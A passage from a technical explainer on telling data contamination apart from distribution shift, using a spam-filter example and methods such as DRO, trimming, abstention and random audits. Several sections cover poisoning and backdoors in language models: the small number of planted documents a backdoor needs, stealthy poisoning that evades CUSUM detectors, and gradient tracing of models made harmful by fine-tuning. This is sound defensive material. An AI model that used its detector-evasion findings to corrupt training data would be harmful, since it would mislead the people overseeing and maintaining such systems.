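Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment, but an eight-point gain on motor faults would matter to people who run motors. It is hard to know in advance which method to use. The four best scores come from three methods, and one that led on kitchens when the input was video and sound did slightly worse than ERM on motors. The last column suggests that labelled data from the new environment, where a team can get them, help more than a cleverer training method.

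### Larger pretraining

Another way to prepare for shift is to start from a model trained on much more varied data, so that less of the data it later receives will be new to it. For example, a filter built on a large language model has probably learned from many scams that never reached this office. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, scores highly on standard shift benchmarks even without training on them.

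These scores may overstate how well such models handle new data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggested that CLIP's pretraining data may overlap with the tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticized DomainBed's rules for not addressing pretrained models, which may have learned about the hidden environment during pretraining. A safer test would use data created after the model's pretraining ended.

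A model can also lose some of this breadth if it is later trained on a narrow range of data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) grouped 44,785 problems by meaning and used reinforcement learning to train language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one part of the range. The models improved on similar problems, but they improved less on more distant ones and did significantly worse than before on the most distant. A team that fine-tunes a general model on its own mail should therefore also test it on mail from elsewhere.

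### What a guarantee requires

No method can guarantee good performance under every possible shift, so the user must either assume a limit on the shift or test for it. The limit can be stated as a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A model's error rate can't rise by more than this distance. The change in spammers' spelling turned 200 of every 1,000 messages from misspelled spam into well-spelled spam, which is a distance of 0.2. The spelling rule's error rate rose by the full 20 percentage points, so no smaller limit on the rise would hold in general.

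Measuring such a distance is often impractical. Klivans and colleagues note that the number of examples needed to test whether two distributions are close can grow exponentially with the number of features. They propose a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, and accepts or rejects the deployment data as a whole. If it accepts, its error rate on that data is, with high probability, below a stated limit. It must also accept, with high probability, when the deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, because otherwise it could avoid errors by always rejecting.

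One of their techniques is based on where the plausible rules disagree. Suppose all the rules that fit the training mail perfectly, including the correct one, agree on every message except those with encrypted attachments, which were rare in training. If 1% of deployment messages have encrypted attachments, any of these rules will have an error rate of at most 1%, however much the rest of the mail has changed. If 30% have them, the learner rejects. A rejection doesn't prove that the model would fail, since the rule the learner chose might be the correct one.

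Klivans and colleagues give fast algorithms for learning several kinds of rule, including *halfspaces*, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. These algorithms assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they need training inputs that follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to simple neural networks that predict numbers. The assumption about the training data seems hard to avoid. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without any such assumption, even learning halfspaces in this way is at least as hard as a long-standing problem in learning theory with no known efficient solution.

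### Learners that may abstain

Rejecting a whole year's mail because some of it looks unfamiliar is wasteful. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner abstain on individual messages instead. Their method, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a filter on the labelled mail in the usual way.
2. Search for another rule that agrees with the filter on the training mail but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled deployment messages.
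3. Abstain on every message where the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining messages until no such rule is left.

If one of the rules under consideration is correct, the filter can't be wrong about many of the remaining messages, because otherwise the search would have found the correct rule. This holds for any deployment mail, including mail from an opponent who knows the filter and the training data. Suppose a spammer sends 10,000 copies of a message that the filter wrongly accepts. A filter that classifies each message separately will accept them all. Rejectron processes the whole batch together, so it can find another rule that fits the training mail just as well and blocks every copy.

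The guarantee limits mistakes on deployment mail and abstentions on mail like the training mail. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that without the second limit, a learner could avoid all mistakes by always abstaining. No learner can guarantee few abstentions on deployment mail, which, as *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes, may be very different from the training mail. But the abstention rate on deployment mail is at most the rate on training mail plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. With a 2% rate on training mail and a distance of 0.2, the filter would abstain on at most 22% of deployment messages.

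This protection takes more data. Without shift, if one of the rules available to a learner is perfect, the learner's error falls roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the rules are. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(d/n) is about the best possible under arbitrary shift. For d = 10 and 100,000 messages, the error would be 1% instead of 0.01%, before constants and logarithmic factors. The office also has to collect a batch of mail before deciding where to abstain, and someone has to read the messages on which the filter abstains. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstentions may affect some people more than others, for example customers who write in a language that was rare in the training data.

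Rejectron assumes that the right label for each message stays the same, so it does not protect against concept shift. It would confidently block the newsletter that the staff now want, because the training mail contained many copies labelled "spam".

Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that any efficient learner that can reject whole datasets can be used to build one that abstains on single messages, if both must work for every training distribution. When the first learner rejects a dataset, it has found some difference between training and deployment mail. The new learner uses such differences to divide the mail into regions. It abstains in regions where nearly all the messages come from deployment and uses the first learner's rules in regions which that learner accepts.

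*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends abstention to systems that learn a series of actions by imitating an expert. Such a system may have to stop partway through a task when its situation no longer resembles those in the expert's demonstrations.

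## When the remedy for one problem worsens another

Methods that protect a model from bad training data usually reduce the influence of examples that fit poorly. Many methods that prepare a model for shift increase the influence of those examples, because they may come from a group that will be more common later. When both problems are present, treating one can therefore make the other worse.

### The order of moves

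Blanchet and colleagues trace this contrast to who moves first, the learner or its opponent. Suppose the office must choose between its two rules, and spammers can either improve their spelling or hijack accounts in the recipients' address books:

| What spammers do | Spelling rule's error rate | Sender rule's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Improve their spelling | 25% | 8% |
| Hijack known accounts | 5% | 20% |

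Under shift, the office chooses a rule and the spammers then respond. The worst-case error rate is 25% for the spelling rule and 20% for the sender rule, so a cautious office picks the sender rule. If the spammers moved first and the office could see what they had done, it could pick the better rule each time and its error rate would never exceed 8%.

Contamination gives the learner part of this advantage, because a corrupted sample contains some evidence of what the adversary did. Against shift, DRO prepares for the worst distribution near the training data, which is a *min-max* problem. Against contamination, the learner can look for the most favourable clean distribution that could lie behind the sample, which is a *min-min* problem:

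minimize over θ: the minimum over Q in R of E_Q[loss(θ, example)]

The *rectification set* R contains the clean distributions that the learner considers possible. The DRO formula has a maximum in place of the second minimum. In trimming, for instance, R contains every dataset left after deleting a fixed share of the examples, and the learner picks the deletion and the model that together give the lowest loss. Kuhn and colleagues note that this optimistic version of DRO reproduces many estimators from robust statistics, and Blanchet and colleagues describe a choice of R that gives the median.

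The learner can also move suspicious points instead of deleting them. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits the total movement, but counts one long move as less than many short moves that add up to the same distance. If each move counts as the square root of its distance, moving one point by 100 counts as 10, while moving 100 points by 1 each counts as 100. The learner therefore moves a few distant points. With squared distance, the totals would be 10,000 and 100, and the method would shift all the data a little. On option prices, the method reduced the average percentage error by 6.3% compared with the baselines. It would also move a genuine but extreme price, because the distance rule doesn't distinguish such a price from an error.

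An optimistic learner needs a limit on how many messages it may delete. On the office's 1,000 clean messages, the spelling rule makes 50 mistakes and the sender rule makes 80. If the learner may delete 5% of the messages, the spelling rule's training error falls to zero and the sender rule's to about 3%. If it may delete 8%, both fall to zero, and the learner can no longer use training error to choose between the rules.

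Min-min problems are also harder to solve. Blanchet and colleagues note that they are typically non-convex, so a method that improves the model step by step can get stuck on a poor solution. If the first model fits the corrupted examples, the clean ones have high losses, and trimming removes the clean ones instead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes choosing which examples to trim as a family of NP-hard problems.

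### One hundred messages

Suppose the office has 100 training messages. Ninety are ordinary mail, five are genuine letters from the tax authority, and five are scams that imitate those letters, which a spammer has marked "legitimate". The current filter classifies both the genuine tax letters and the scams as spam, so each of those ten messages has a loss of 2, while every other message has a loss of 0.1.

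A common form of DRO minimizes the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. With α = 10%, the next training step uses only the ten high-loss messages, the same ten that trimming a tenth of the data would delete.

| Method | Weight on ordinary mail | Weight on genuine letters | Weight on scams | Loss it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
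| ERM | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.29 |
| DRO on the worst tenth | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Trimming a tenth | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |

DRO pushes the filter to accept the scams along with the letters, and trimming removes all the letters from its training data. The office would want to delete the scams and keep the letters, perhaps giving the letters extra weight if it expects more of them. But the two groups have equal losses, so no rule based on loss alone can separate them, whatever the value of α or the trimming share.

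Other information can separate them:

- **Source.** If records show that one hijacked account supplied all five scams, the office can delete everything from that account.
- **Group labels.** If the office knows which messages claim to come from the tax authority, it can stop a filter from deleting them all. This helps when the other high-loss messages are scattered errors, but here the scams would carry the same group label as the letters.
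- **A trusted set.** A few letters that the tax authority has confirmed would show what genuine ones look like.

If only ten messages are in doubt, someone can read them all. The worst tenth of a million training messages would be 100,000, but checking a random 200 of those would show what share is corrupt to within about seven percentage points. Trimming is the greater danger if nearly all are genuine, and DRO is the greater danger if most are corrupt.

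### How bad data destabilize DRO

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this conflict on real data. They trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. Two forms of DRO had lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The DRO loss fell steadily, so the optimization was working, but lowering the loss did not reliably make the classifier more accurate.

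The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while DRO again became inaccurate and unstable.

The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because the researchers knew those examples were wrong. The 1,000 removed examples may include many defendants whose records were correct but whose behaviour was hard to predict. ERM misclassified about 31% of test cases on the original data, so high losses were common.

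DRO can still be worth using on imperfect data. When the task was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, CVaR raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.9% to 66.4%. However, average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8% and varied far more during training, with its standard deviation rising from 0.7 to 11.5 percentage points.

Outliers cause a different problem for DRO based on a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose 5% of the training messages lie 100 units from where they belong. The training distribution is about 0.05 × 100 = 5 units from the clean one. Even if the real shift moves each message by only 0.1, a set centred on the training data may need a radius of about 5.1 to contain the deployment distribution. Training would then guard against shifts about 50 times as large as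 the real one, probably reducing accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) makes the point that outliers can require a large radius.

### How filters remove rare groups

Data filters can remove a minority group along with the outliers. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection* (2025) tested a filter on simulated data with a majority group, a minority group and clear outliers. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter removed only the outliers, but at 0.05 it removed the minority group too. Someone who didn't already know about the minority group would have had little reason to prefer 0.1.

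In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a filter meant to protect privacy by discarding examples that a model would otherwise memorize. Memorization can reveal whether a particular example was in the training data. They tested the filter on handwritten digits, where most even digits were red and most odd ones blue, and varied the share of digits with the less common colour for their group.

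| Share of digits with the rare colour | Removed from the rare groups | Removed from the common groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| 5% | 21% to 28% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| 10% | 9% to 12% | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| 25% | 3% to 4% | 0.8% to 1.1% |

These figures imply that the filter removed about 1.6% of all the digits each time. Removing that much can eliminate a group that makes up 0.5% of the data, but not one that makes up 25%. A low overall removal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a small group was removed. The models also lost more accuracy on the rare groups than on the common ones.

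The model did memorize rare examples more, so a filter that targets memorization will tend to remove them even when it works as intended. Modi and colleagues tested this with no filter and 25% of the digits in the rare colour, measuring how well an outsider could tell whether one planted digit had been in the training data or not. For a digit from a rare group, some test results were about 3.1 times as likely in one of these cases as in the other, compared with only about 1.04 times for a digit from a common group. In a deployment where the rare colour became common, the same filter would have removed the examples the model most needed.

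Filtering can hide this harm if the test data go through the same filter. *Beyond the Model* (2026), which studied predictions of patient deaths, warns that a filter could raise accuracy by removing all the difficult cases. It treats removing more of one class than another without a good reason as a strong sign of a biased filter. But the paper accepts removing physically implausible measurements as reasonable. A recorded heart rate of 900 is an error whatever the model predicts, whereas a rate of 190 may belong to one of the sickest patients. A team should therefore report how much a filter removes from each class and known group. It should also test the model on cases the filter would have rejected, after checking that their labels are right.

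### Trimming first, then training on the worst cases

Zhai and colleagues proposed a combined method, DORO. At each training step, it ignores the share ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The version based on CVaR gave these accuracies on the worst group:

| Task | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Recognize blond hair | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
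| Detect toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped on all three tasks, although the gain on the reoffending task was small and the results for toxic comments were uncertain by two to four percentage points. On CelebA, trimming also reduced the variation in average accuracy during training from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points.

The method assumes that corrupted examples have higher losses than rare genuine ones. Suppose it removes the five messages with the highest losses from the office's 100, then trains on the five with the highest losses among the remaining 95. If the scams have a loss of 3 and the letters a loss of 2, it removes the scams and trains on the letters, as the office wants. But if the spammer makes the scams look more like ordinary mail and their loss falls to 1.5, the method removes the letters and trains only on the scams. This is worse than using DRO alone,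 which would have included the letters.

In CelebA, Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the data are bad, while the smallest group makes up about 0.8%, which leaves little room for error when trimming. Accuracy on the worst group was highest when the method trimmed 0.5% of the examples, and trimming too many reduced it. The method doesn't need group labels for training, but Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the trimming share and the best version of each model. They tried several ways to choose without those labels, and none was satisfactory.

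*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea to models that predict how long patients will survive. A standard loss for these models compares each patient who dies with all the patients still under observation at that time. Removing one patient therefore changes the losses of others, so the learner can't simply sort the examples and delete the worst. The algorithm instead alternates between three small updates: it reduces the weight of suspected outliers, increases the weight of the hardest remaining patients, and adjusts the model. On two standard datasets, it substantially improved performance on the worst group. For ordinary losses, where each example's loss is calculated separately, the method reduces to trimming followed by CVaR, so it relies on the same ranking.

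### A guarantee for both problems

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where data is contaminated before training and the distribution shifts afterwards. They require a sensible method to reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there is no contamination. An earlier method, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, fails the first requirement because, as the allowed shift shrinks to zero, it turns into a variant of CVaR, which gives outliers more weight.

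Their own method covers models that add up weighted features, such as a simple spam filter with weights w. It works as follows:

1. Assume that the features of deployment messages may move by an average distance of up to ρ from those of clean messages, while the labels stay the same. Moving a message's features by 0.1 changes its score by at most 0.1 times the length of w, written ‖w‖.
2. Choose a convex loss that changes by at most ζ for each unit of change in the score. The worst-case loss then has a simple form:

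   worst-case loss = average loss on clean data + ρ × ζ × ‖w‖

3. Minimize this sum in small steps. Only the first term depends on the training data, and each step needs an average over clean examples. Replace that average with a robust mean.

This avoids the conflict in the 100 messages because it protects against shift by keeping the model's weights small, rather than by counting high-loss messages more heavily.

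If the clean features have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the final worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times ‖w*‖σζ√ε, where w* is the best set of weights. This result holds even under nasty noise and requires on the order of d/ε examples for d features, up to logarithmic factors. Because of the square root, reducing corruption from 4% to 1% only halves the bound. At 5% corruption, √ε is about 0.22, so the guarantee may still allow the filter to misclassify every letter from the tax authority.

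The proof's assumptions are narrow. They exclude squared loss, whose slope has no upper limit. Under this kind of shift, any loss that grows faster than linearly can have an infinite worst case. For spam filtering, the assumptions also exclude changes to what counts as spam.

Nobody has proved a comparable result for deep networks. Their losses are not convex in the weights, and the simple formula for the worst case requires the score to be a weighted sum. Li and colleagues leave non-convex losses to future work.

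Zhai and colleagues prove guarantees that don't require a linear model. One applies to the model with the lowest possible DORO loss, which they say is generally difficult to find for neural networks. The other applies to any model but can be very loose. It limits the worst group's average loss to the larger of three times the CVaR after trimming and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where α is the smallest group's share of the data and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss on clean data. With their estimates for CelebA, 0.5% bad data and a smallest group of 0.8%, the second quantity is about 27σ. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is informative about the worst group's error rate only if σ is below about 0.04.

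## Finding out which problem a failing model has

Remedies for bad training data and for shift can work against each other, so a team should find out why its model is failing before it changes anything. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Each can rule out some explanations but can also give a misleading result.

### Two trusted sets

The team first needs two trusted sets, one of examples from the time of training and one of recent examples from deployment. A validation set held back at random from the training data can't replace them, because it has the same faults as the rest of that data. Three of the earlier examples show what happens:

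| Problem | Error rates on the validation set | True error rates in use |
|---|---|---|
| People mislabel many newsletters | Filter A 9%, filter B 6% | Filter A 5%, filter B 10% |
| A spammer plants 50 messages | Spelling rule 9.5%, sender rule 7.6% | Spelling rule 5%, sender rule 8% |
| Spammers' spelling improves after training | Spelling rule 5%, sender rule 8% | Spelling rule 25%, sender rule 8% |

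In every row, the worse filter scores better on the validation set. In the last row, the validation set's labels are all correct, but its data is out of date.

The older trusted set should come from a copy that a suspected intruder couldn't have altered, such as a backup of the mail server. A specialist should label a random sample of it by the standards that applied when the mail arrived. For example, the staff may have since subscribed to a newsletter they used to report as spam. If the specialist marks the old copies "legitimate", the filter will seem to have learned from wrong labels, when really the correct label has changed.

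Some uses of a trusted set allow almost no mistakes in it. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that poisoning one of the poison detector's 100 trusted images cut the share of poison it caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. In the same study, a method for removing backdoors cut an attack's success rate to 12.58% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.82% when eight of them were poisoned. The next step, measuring error rates, tolerates mistakes much better, since eight wrong labels in 1,000 can change the result by at most 0.8 percentage points.

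### Comparing errors on the two sets

| Errors on the older set | Errors on the recent set | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Shift, including new disguises by spammers |
| High | High | Bad training data, or a model that is too simple or badly trained |
| Low | Low | A failure confined to rare inputs, such as a backdoor or an attack on one supplier |
| High | Low | Bad training data or a weak model, with recent mail that happens to be easier |

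With 500 messages in each set, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 25% is unmistakable, but a rise from 5% to 8% could be due to chance, which alone typically produces a difference of about 1.6 points. With 2,000 messages in each set, the typical chance difference falls to 0.8 points. The team should also compare errors for each kind of message and each sender, since the average can look normal even when the filter blocks every message from one supplier.

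It also helps to know when the errors began. If they started when the team installed a newly trained model, the new training data or code is the likely cause. If the model hadn't changed, the incoming data probably did. A backdoor is the exception, because it can go unused for months until someone sends the trigger.

The NSA and its partners, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), offer the rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attack. The rule is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but the speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause. Two of the guidance's examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, could happen overnight, and a patient attacker can plant a few poisoned examples a week.

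### Testing whether the data have changed

A *two-sample test* compares old and recent data and calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. Teams commonly treat a result below 5% as a sign of change. Most of these tests don't need labels for the recent data, so they can use far more of it than a trusted set contains.

Images and messages have too many features for a simple comparison. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated many shifts in two image datasets and measured how often different tests noticed them:

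| What the test compares | 100 recent images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing classifier's probabilities for each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| How often the classifier predicts each class | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Each pixel separately | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Whether a new classifier can tell old images from recent ones | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method uses the team's existing model and compares the probabilities it assigns to each class on old and recent data. With ten classes, each comparison must pass a threshold ten times as strict, so that making ten comparisons doesn't cause extra false alarms. When only a tenth of the images had changed, the method detected just 54% of shifts with 1,000 recent images, so a negative result from a small sample is weak evidence that the data hasn't shifted.

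A positive result doesn't identify the kind of shift. The office's spelling rule flagged 37% of the mail at training time. After spammers' spelling improves, it flags 17%, and with 1,000 messages from each period, chance can't explain the drop. But the rule would also flag 17% if the spelling had stayed the same and spam had fallen from 40% to about 17% of the mail. The recent trusted set can distinguish these two cases, because its labels show what share of the mail is spam and how much of that spam the rule misses. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in the inputs, in the label frequencies and in the relationship between them.

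A real change in the data may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear difference between the standard training and test sets of the MNIST digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Classifiers still perform well despite this difference. To check whether a shift does harm, the researchers suggest labelling the recent examples that look least like the old ones and measuring the model's errors on those. The result overstates the model's overall error rate if most recent data still resemble the old data, but the method needs few labels.

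Repeating a test for shift causes false alarms. Running one daily with a 5% threshold produces about 18 a year on average when nothing has changed. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) limits false alarms with a betting scheme. A model repeatedly predicts which of two samples is more recent, and a running total grows when it is right and shrinks when it is wrong. The total starts at 1, and the alarm goes off if it reaches 100. Without a shift the bets are fair, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. In a flight simulator, the measured false-alarm rate was 0.67%. The method detected a change in camera angle in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 time steps.

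A drift alarm is poor evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a drift detector on data from networks of connected devices while an attacker flipped labels, and found no clear overlap between the alarms and the flipped labels. An attacker may also design files to escape detection. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attackers who must fool both a malware classifier and the drift detector that chooses which files analysts will inspect.

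### What a random audit can find

If the model does badly on the older trusted set, someone should check a random sample of its training data. Suppose the training set has 100 million documents. Accidents have put errors into 5% of them, and an attacker has planted another 250. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 accidental errors, and the error rate in the sample will usually be close to the true rate:

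margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The size of the training set hardly affects how many documents need checking, so a sample of 1,000 would also be enough for a set of a billion. When the error rate is unknown, a small pilot audit can show how many more documents to check, as Gligić and Farahi recommend for their correction. If 10 of the first 200 documents are wrong, checking about 1,800 in total will reduce the margin of error to one percentage point.

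The same audit will almost certainly miss the attack. The expected number of planted documents in the sample is 1,000 × 250 / 100,000,000, or 0.0025. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, someone must read n documents, where:

(1 − 250/100,000,000)^n = 0.05

This gives n ≈ 1.2 million. At one minute per document, one person would need about ten working years to read them all. The sample would contain about 60,000 accidental errors and three planted documents.

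An audit measures what share of the data is bad. That is the right measure for accidental errors, but whether a simple backdoor works depends on the number of planted examples rather than their share.

The reader must also recognize a planted document. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, professional annotators missed over 86% of correctly labelled poison. Annotators in the study caught 91.67% of the images with flipped labels and wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean ones. If readers also missed 86% of planted documents, they would need to read at least 8.5 million documents for a 95% chance of identifying one.

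Errors scattered evenly over the sample suggest ordinary noise. Errors concentrated in one kind of message or one source may come from an attack, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly, as the volunteers did with the Enron mail. If the audit finds hardly any errors and the model still does badly on the older trusted set, widespread noise is not the cause. The problem may instead be a training fault, or poison that is rare or correctly labeled.

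Auditing one source at a time works much better if the team knows which source to check. If a website supplied 1,000 of the documents, including all 250 planted ones, reading 11 of those 1,000 gives a 95% chance of finding a planted one. But if the team doesn't know which source to check, and all 100 million documents come in batches of 1,000, reading 11 from every batch means reading 1.1 million documents, about as many as before.

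### When poison detectors lose power

Automatic detectors can check all the data, but an attacker can plan for them. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested a detector called CUSUM on data for *world models*, which robots and other agents use to predict the results of their actions. CUSUM adds up a trusted model's prediction errors along a sequence of events and raises an alarm when the total gets too high.

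In a simulated pushing task, the CUSUM detector caught 40% of crude poisoning with a false-alarm rate of 6%. When the attackers kept their changes about as large as the model's normal prediction errors, the detector had little to add up and caught only 8%. In a walking task, it caught 10% of the stealthier poisoning with a false-alarm rate of 10%, no better than flagging data at random.

Stealth generally reduced the damage. The stealthier attack lowered the agent's score by 8% in the pushing task and 11% in the walking task, but by 25% in another task. The attackers knew the model and could change a tenth of 5,000 training examples, so the study shows what a capable insider could do. It also shows that data may be poisoned even when a detector flags nothing.

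Detectors may not work on new kinds of data either. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested existing poison detectors and anomaly detectors from industrial inspection on pictures of military vehicles and found both inadequate. Before relying on a detector, a team can measure its false alarms on the team's own trusted data.

### Tracing a failure back to its source

Tracing starts from a known failure, such as a scam that the filter accepted, which narrows the search. One method compares *gradients*, the changes that each example would make to the model in training. If training on an old message would change the filter in much the same way as teaching it to accept the scam, that message may have helped cause the failure.

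Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied this to language models that had started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time in one model and 86.5% in another, where guessing would give 50%. Even in the second model, if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the secure code would catch only about 22% of the insecure code.

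Suspect examples may not be malicious. Reddy and colleagues also took a standard fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. The success rate of an automated attack on safety training fell by up to 22% in models trained on the rest. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, and nobody had planted these to do harm.

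Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, trace a failure to the training examples behind it by elimination. They group the examples by their effect on the model, rule out the groups that the failure doesn't depend on, and repeat until only a small set remains. Across their tests, over 98.4% of the examples they identified were poisoned, and they found over 96.8% of the poisoned examples. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that this method works less well when the training data are unbalanced, as an office's mail usually is.

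Identifying the source is often enough. *UTrace* (2024) ranks the owners who contributed data by their responsibility for a failure, and its tests included ordinary mistakes as well as ten poisoning attacks. Because someone always ranks first, even when no one has poisoned the data, the office should also trace some of the filter's everyday errors for comparison. It should suspect an account only if that account's influence on how the filter handled the scam is unusually strong.

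If a language model looks up documents while answering, the fault may lie in those documents rather than in its training data. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora* (2026) describes a detector for this case. With one setting, the detector caught over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested, and with another it kept false alarms below 10%. A more balanced setting caught over 80% of attacks.

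A team that has only the finished model can't trace a failure to the training data, but it can test how the model behaves. Thota and Nilizadeh made small changes to documents that preserved their meaning, and found that poisoned summarizers reacted two to three times as strongly as clean ones. This test identified every poisoned model with no false alarms, and still caught 95% to 98% when attackers tried to evade it. The study compared poisoned models with clean ones, so the test might also flag a model trained on carelessly written summaries.

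### Retraining without the suspect source

The most direct test is to remove the suspect source, retrain and see whether the failure disappears. When the office deletes the 50 planted messages, the spelling rule is back to 50 training errors, fewer than the sender rule's 80, so ERM chooses the spelling rule again.

Results vary between training runs, so the team should train several models without the source and several without an equally large random part of the data. If only the first group improves, the source probably caused the failure. If the failing model is a large language model, the team may be able to run this test on a smaller one, since Souly and colleagues found in their experiments that the number of documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly depended on model size.

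If the failure remains after one source is removed, that source may still be part of the cause. Suppose three accounts each planted 200 documents for the same backdoor. Removing any one account's documents leaves 400, well above the 250 that were enough in those experiments. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would be scattered over thousands of websites, so removing one site would change almost nothing. The team should therefore remove all the suspected sources together and put them back one at a time.

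Removing a source can also cause a new failure. If the hijacked account had received most of the letters from the tax authority, the retrained filter may start blocking those letters. The team should run the retrained model on both trusted sets, not only on the inputs that first caused concern.

### Evidence of intent

Suppose the failure traces back to 50 badly spelled messages from known addresses, all marked "not spam". A spammer may have planted them, a new employee may have misunderstood the buttons, or the staff may have decided to accept all mail from their contacts. In the last case, the labels are right and the trusted sets need updating. All three causes can produce the same 50 records, so, as in the proof about malicious noise, no test of the data can tell them apart.

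The office therefore needs evidence from outside the data. Access logs may show that all 50 labels came from a foreign address at night, or a short conversation with the new employee may explain them. Logs are useful only if an intruder couldn't have rewritten them, which is one reason to keep the signed, append-only records that the NSA guidance recommends. Even then, logs identify only the account, not the person using it.

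The timing of bad edits can also be a clue. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. If bad edits were spread evenly over the 15 days between snapshots, about one in 360 would fall in the final hour. If 20 out of 50 do, coincidence is not a credible explanation. An attacker could have made them, but so could a faulty program that updates pages just before each snapshot. The edit history may show which account made the changes and what else it has edited.

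Sometimes the evidence is inconclusive. The office can still delete the 50 messages if their labels are wrong, but it should also reset the passwords of the mailboxes involved. Resetting them wastes a few minutes if the cause was an accident, but if it was a spammer, leaving them unchanged would let the attack continue.

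## Retraining filters and detectors on data that opponents supply

Spam filters and malware detectors need regular retraining because their opponents keep changing tactics, and much of the new training data comes from those opponents. Deleting a spammer's 50 messages from the training data repairs an office's filter, but new mail can poison it again at the next retraining.

A single malicious file can involve a wrong label, shift and poisoning at once. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of a program to public scanning services, read the results, and change the code until no scanner flags it. The finished program differs from the malware that existing detectors were trained on, which is a shift. A company that takes its labels from the same scanners will record the program as harmless, which is a labelling error. If the company then trains on it,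 the developer has corrupted the training set, which counts as poisoning if the developer did it to change the detector.

Companies use scanners' labels because expert labels are expensive. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) calls this cost the main obstacle to retraining, since an expert must take each program apart by hand or run it in an isolated test environment. Researchers rely on scanners too. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) labelled Android apps harmless if no antivirus product flagged them and malicious if at least four did. They discarded apps with one to three flags, which makes the labels more reliable but removes cases that a deployed detector must classify.

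### How random test splits flatter a detector

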